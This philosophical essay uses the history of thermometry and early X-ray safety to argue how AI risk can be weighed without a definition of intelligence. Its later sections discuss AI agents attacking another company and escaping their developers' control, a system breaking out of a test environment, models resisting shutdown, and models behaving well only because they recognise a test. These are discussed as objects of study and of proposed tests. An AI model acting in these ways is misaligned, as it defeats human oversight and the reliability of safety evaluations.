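The earliest instruments for comparing heat, now often called thermoscopes, could only rank things from colder to hotter. Liquid moved along a glass tube as the air warmed or cooled, but nobody could show that equal movements meant equal changes in heat. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker marked his instruments by his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, quotes the complaint. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish a true thermometer from a thermoscope.

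A shared temperature scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best thermometers of the 1770s gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, though boiling water had seemed an obvious fixed point. The differences were partly due to air pressure. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that air dissolved in the water also mattered. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at a specified pressure turned out to be a more reliable standard than the water itself.

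Fixed points did not settle the readings between them. Suppose three thermometers contain different liquids, and each has 0 marked at freezing, 100 at boiling and equal divisions in between. NYU's notes give these readings for the same three temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer he already knew to be accurate.

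The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the nineteenth century without escaping this circularity. He reasoned that an object can have only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree even when their makers vary the details. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove them correct, because instruments can agree and all be wrong.

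Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to develop better theories and instruments, and then correct the standard with them. Henry Cavendish, for example, measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly down to that point, which nobody had shown. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, and the results converged at around −40 °C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based an absolute scale on a theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. The two men's experiments then helped connect this abstract scale to real gas thermometers.

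A precise procedure can also give absurd results. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for mercury thermometers. Clay shrinks at high temperatures, so he assumed the shrinkage was proportional to temperature and used it to build a scale. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces came out at 21,877 °F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the sun. The chemist John Frederic Daniell used knowledge that any metalworker had to show that some of Wedgwood's figures were wrong. Silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's scale implied.

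Chang concludes that a concept can have meaning in a new range before anyone can measure it there. People knew that more fuel produces more heat, and they could melt iron without knowing its melting point. Similarly, AI developers know that more training usually makes a model more capable, although they have no agreed scale for ability beyond the human level.

Intelligence may not become measurable in the same way. The philosopher Eran Tal doubted in 2013 that repeated correction would work for psychological constructs such as well-being. Barwich and Chang (2015) are more hopeful in *Sensory Measurements*, because they think tests of smell face the same problems as thermometers did. One standard test gives a single score for the ability to smell. Another gives separate scores for detecting faint odours, telling odours apart and naming them. After surgery removed part of their brain, some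 patients could detect odours as well as before but were worse at identifying them, which is a reason to keep the scores separate. Research on intelligence might likewise end with several quantities instead of one.

### Objections to strict operationalism

Wedgwood had an operational definition of temperature, and anyone with the same clay could repeat his procedure. If that procedure completely defined temperature in his kilns, his figures could not be wrong, and Daniell had no grounds to object. In his article on operationalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the general point that asking whether a measurement is valid makes sense only if the concept means more than the procedure.

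A critic of the AI risk argument who says that intelligence means nothing without an operational definition cannot also complain that a benchmark fails to capture real intelligence. That complaint assumes the word already has a meaning against which to judge the benchmark.

Strict operationalism would also rule out much of physics. When Bridgman criticised general relativity for using concepts too far removed from measurement, Einstein answered that a theory need not allow a separate test of every assertion it makes. Even Bridgman accepted some concepts with only indirect links to measurement, such as the stress inside a solid object. He asked only that the theory as a whole be connected to observation at some point. By this looser standard, "intelligence" and "goals" are acceptable if the theory that contains them predicts something observable.

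The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that a separate concept for every measuring procedure would leave science with endless temperatures and lengths. He argued that scientists have to develop concepts and theories together, and often have to change an operational definition as they learn more. Regnault and Kelvin could not have made their corrections if scientists had been required to settle the definition of temperature first and keep to it.

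It is also unclear what counts as an operation. Bridgman included calculations and other "paper-and-pencil" work. The physicist Henry Margenau pointed out that this makes the requirement trivial, while allowing only laboratory procedures makes it too strict. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine might pass if paper-and-pencil work counts, but it would certainly fail if only laboratory procedures do. By 1938 Bridgman conceded that his statement equating concepts with operations went too far when read out of context.

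Chang keeps a more modest version of the doctrine, which cautions against extending a concept unthinkingly to a range where its usual measurements fail. That caution applies to superintelligence, but it is a reason to check each extension of the concept, not to forbid all extensions.

### X-ray warnings before there was a unit

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and injuries followed within months. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes an experimenter who tried to detect a coin through his own head and lost a patch of hair. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes, and two months after that another researcher reported that his skin had become red and painful. By the end of 1896, many people who worked with the rays had burned their hands.

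At first, scientists did not agree on which quantity to measure. Some thought the rays caused the burns, while others suspected electric charges, ozone or particles of platinum from the tube. Experiments on rats convinced them only in 1900 that the rays were responsible. Meanwhile, some doctors thought the public was too worried. In 1898 Stover, in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, complained that an "unfortunate fear of burns" was hampering surgeons in Denver, and partly blamed a sensational newspaper.

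William Rollins, a Boston dentist, gave useful advice without a unit of radiation. Lambert reports in *Radiation* that Rollins published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use the smallest possible exposure. Rollins also devised a test for the shielding around an X-ray tube. The shielding was adequate if a photographic plate placed outside it did not fog within seven minutes. The threshold was clear and anyone could check it, although fogging was only a proxy for injury.

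Doctors also judged radiation doses by their effect on the skin. An erythema dose was roughly the amount that turned skin red. It was a poor unit, because reddening depends on the patient's age and complexion, and judging it depends on the observer's colour vision. It was still good enough for setting limits. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that workers receive no more than 1% of an erythema dose a month, or 12% a year. The physicist Rolf Sievert proposed 10% a year, according to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. The two limits were close but far too high by later standards. Lambert estimates that Mutscheller's would be about 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers.

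An international committee proposed a proper unit, the roentgen, in 1925, and the International Congress of Radiology adopted it in 1928. It measures radiation by how many electrons it knocks loose from the atoms in a given volume of air. The National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the first international limit in the new unit, 0.2 roentgens a day, to 1934. The first warnings came 32 years before the unit was adopted and 38 years before the limit. Germany's radiological society published safety rules in 1913, before either existed.

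Waiting for a unit of radiation exposure before warning people about X-rays would have been dangerous. In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) estimate that as many as 10 to 25% of people who began using X-rays in 1896 eventually died from radiation, compared with 1 to 2% of those who began in the first years of the twentieth century. The estimates do not show how much of the fall was due to warnings and how much to better equipment, but the roentgen cannot have caused it because it had not yet been defined.

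Measuring the dose did not make X-rays safe. Adamson (1908), in *X-Rays in the Treatment of Diseases of the Skin*, told doctors that improved instruments let them treat patients "with precision and without fear of doing harm". After 1928 most experts thought they could use radiation without causing long-term illness. But in 1944 an American study found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of radiologists' deaths from known causes, compared with 0.44% among other doctors. Doll notes that in 1956 official committees in Britain and the United States still could not estimate the risks of small doses. Scientists had been able to measure the dose for almost thirty years, but they did not know the dose-response relation.

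### Which case AI resembles

The history of X-rays shows that a warning can be sound before its main variable has a unit. But the people who gave those warnings had seen the injuries. Molina and Rowland had not seen any loss of ozone when they warned about CFCs, but they did have measurements of the gases. The classic argument for AI risk was in a weaker position than either:

| | Harm already seen | Harm not yet seen |
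|---|---|---|
| **Main variable measured** | X-rays after 1928 | CFCs in 1974 |
| **Main variable not measured** | X-rays in 1896 | Classic AI risk argument |

X-rays were also easier to test, even in 1896, because an experimenter could switch the tube off, or leave it on for twice as long, and see what changed. An AI researcher can compare two models, but they will usually differ in many ways besides intelligence.

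A later warning about radiation is closer to the AI case. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, roughly in proportion to the dose. Nobody had observed such mutations in people, but Doll says scientists did not question that the result applied to humans. Binding limits still took a long time, which *Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* attributes partly to scientific disputes and institutional caution. Experiments on today's language models are a little like Muller's experiments on flies, since researchers hope to use them to learn about systems that do not yet exist. However, biologists had good reason to think heredity works in much the same way in flies and people, while AI researchers have no comparably well-tested theory of which behaviours will persist as systems become more capable.

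The incidents of 2026, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, bring AI closer to the X-ray case. Warnings that AI systems might escape their developers' control and harm others no longer rest on theory alone. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether humanity could permanently lose control. X-ray burns were a real sign of danger but a poor guide to its extent. For decades, experts generally believed that doctors could avoid causing cancer by avoiding visible damage to tissue. Likewise, a contained AI incident does not show that a catastrophe will follow, or that preventing similar incidents would be enough to avoid one.

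The cause of such incidents is also open to dispute, as the cause of the burns was until 1900. Experimenters could rerun the agents in a simulation and change one condition at a time. Good records would help too, even if nobody can yet interpret them fully. In *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896*, Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues (2019) used old descriptions of X-ray machines that no longer exist to estimate the doses in modern units. If developers recorded an agent's version, permissions, harness and number of attempts, researchers might later be able to reconstruct AI incidents in a similar way.

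### What follows from an undefined term

X-ray tubes burned people's skin in 1896, before the roentgen was defined as a unit of radiation exposure. The lack of a definition therefore does not show that a risk is absent. It also weakens reassurances as much as warnings, because the claim that AI will become intelligent enough to be dangerous and the claim that it will not both depend on the undefined word "intelligent".

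Critics can avoid this problem by claiming only that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous, not that it is safe. Suppose someone warns that a new bridge gives off "bad energy". The lack of a definition doesn't prove that the bridge is harmless, but no sensible official would close it. X-rays deserved more concern because they had burned people's hands. When a term is undefined, the decision has to depend on the other evidence and on the harm that waiting for more could do. For AI, that evidence includes the tests and incidents already described, and people can debate how strong it is without first agreeing on what intelligence means.

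An undefined term is a bigger problem when a rule needs a threshold, as a law on AGI would. Regulators can use a proxy, as Rollins did with his photographic plate, but someone has to show how the proxy relates to the harm.

Probabilities are also hard to interpret when their terms are undefined. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI will pass a certain set of professional exams by 2035, and a 10% chance that one will be able to do every job as well as a person by then. She could put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% or 10%, depending on which of these she counts as AGI. Two forecasters who both answer 30% may be predicting different events, so it would not make sense to average their answers. Carlsmith's estimates are easier to interpret because he breaks the argument into steps and gives one of them a dollar figure, but readers could still disagree about whether a particular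 system had sought power.

### What rank order can support

A thermoscope can support some firm conclusions even when nobody knows the temperatures involved. If it shows that one pan of water is hotter than another, and wax melts in the cooler pan, the same wax will melt in the hotter one. But the readings are only ordinal, so they cannot show how much hotter the hotter pan is.

A comparison between AI systems can work the same way. Suppose one system has broken out of a test environment, and a newer one is at least as good at every skill the escape required. The newer system can probably break out too if it has the same access and makes the same attempt, so its developer has good reason to strengthen the environment before testing the system there. The comparison covers only ability, not whether the newer system will try.

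Rank order can also justify precautions. Rollins's advice to use the smallest possible exposure assumes only that more radiation is at least as harmful as less. Giving an AI agent fewer permissions is sensible for the same reason. But rank order does not show how much each reduction lowers the risk. A doctor needs some X-rays to find a broken bone, and a company needs to give an agent some permissions to get any work done. They need to know roughly how large the risks and benefits are to decide how much radiation or access to allow.

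Rank order also cannot show when a system will reach a dangerous level. If each new model is better than the last, the next could still be well short of that level or well past it. A developer who knows only the order can justify testing every new model before release, but cannot work out how many models remain before one is dangerous.

### Predictions that survive any result

The critics' best reply is that vague terms can make a prediction compatible with every possible result. The philosopher Karl Popper measured a theory's empirical content by how much it rules out. The CFC warning ruled out a great deal, including the possibility that the gases were as plentiful above 50 km as near the ground.

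Compare this with the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will seek power. If the next model does not seek power, a defender can say it was not intelligent enough. If a much more capable model does not either, the defender can say it was hiding its intentions. Both answers could be true. But if the defender will give one of them whenever a model does not seek power, no result can count against the claim, and power-seeking in a later model cannot count as a successful prediction.

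Bridgman saw a similar problem in statements about the size of the electron. Physicists had calculated its diameter by assuming that the equations of electrodynamics, which they had tested at larger scales, also held at very small ones. They could not use that diameter to test the assumption. Similarly, if the only sign that a system is "sufficiently intelligent" is that it seeks power, no observation of such systems can test whether intelligence leads to power-seeking.

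Sceptics make the same mistake if they say that machines will never be truly intelligent and then dismiss every task a machine masters as not requiring true intelligence, because no result could refute their claim. Chollet avoided this with ARC-AGI-3 by saying, before the scores rose, that rapid improvement would be real progress.

Defenders of the risk argument can repair the problem without defining intelligence. They could name an ability and a result in advance. For example, they could predict that any model able to complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range will try to prevent its own shutdown at least 1% of the time in a specified test. If the true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempt in 500 runs would be:

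0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066, or about 0.7%

If a model made no attempt in 500 runs, that would therefore be strong evidence against the prediction. A defender might reply that the model behaved well only because it had recognised the test. That reply would be fair if the defender had said beforehand how to check for this, for example by comparing runs where the model mentions being tested with runs where it does not.
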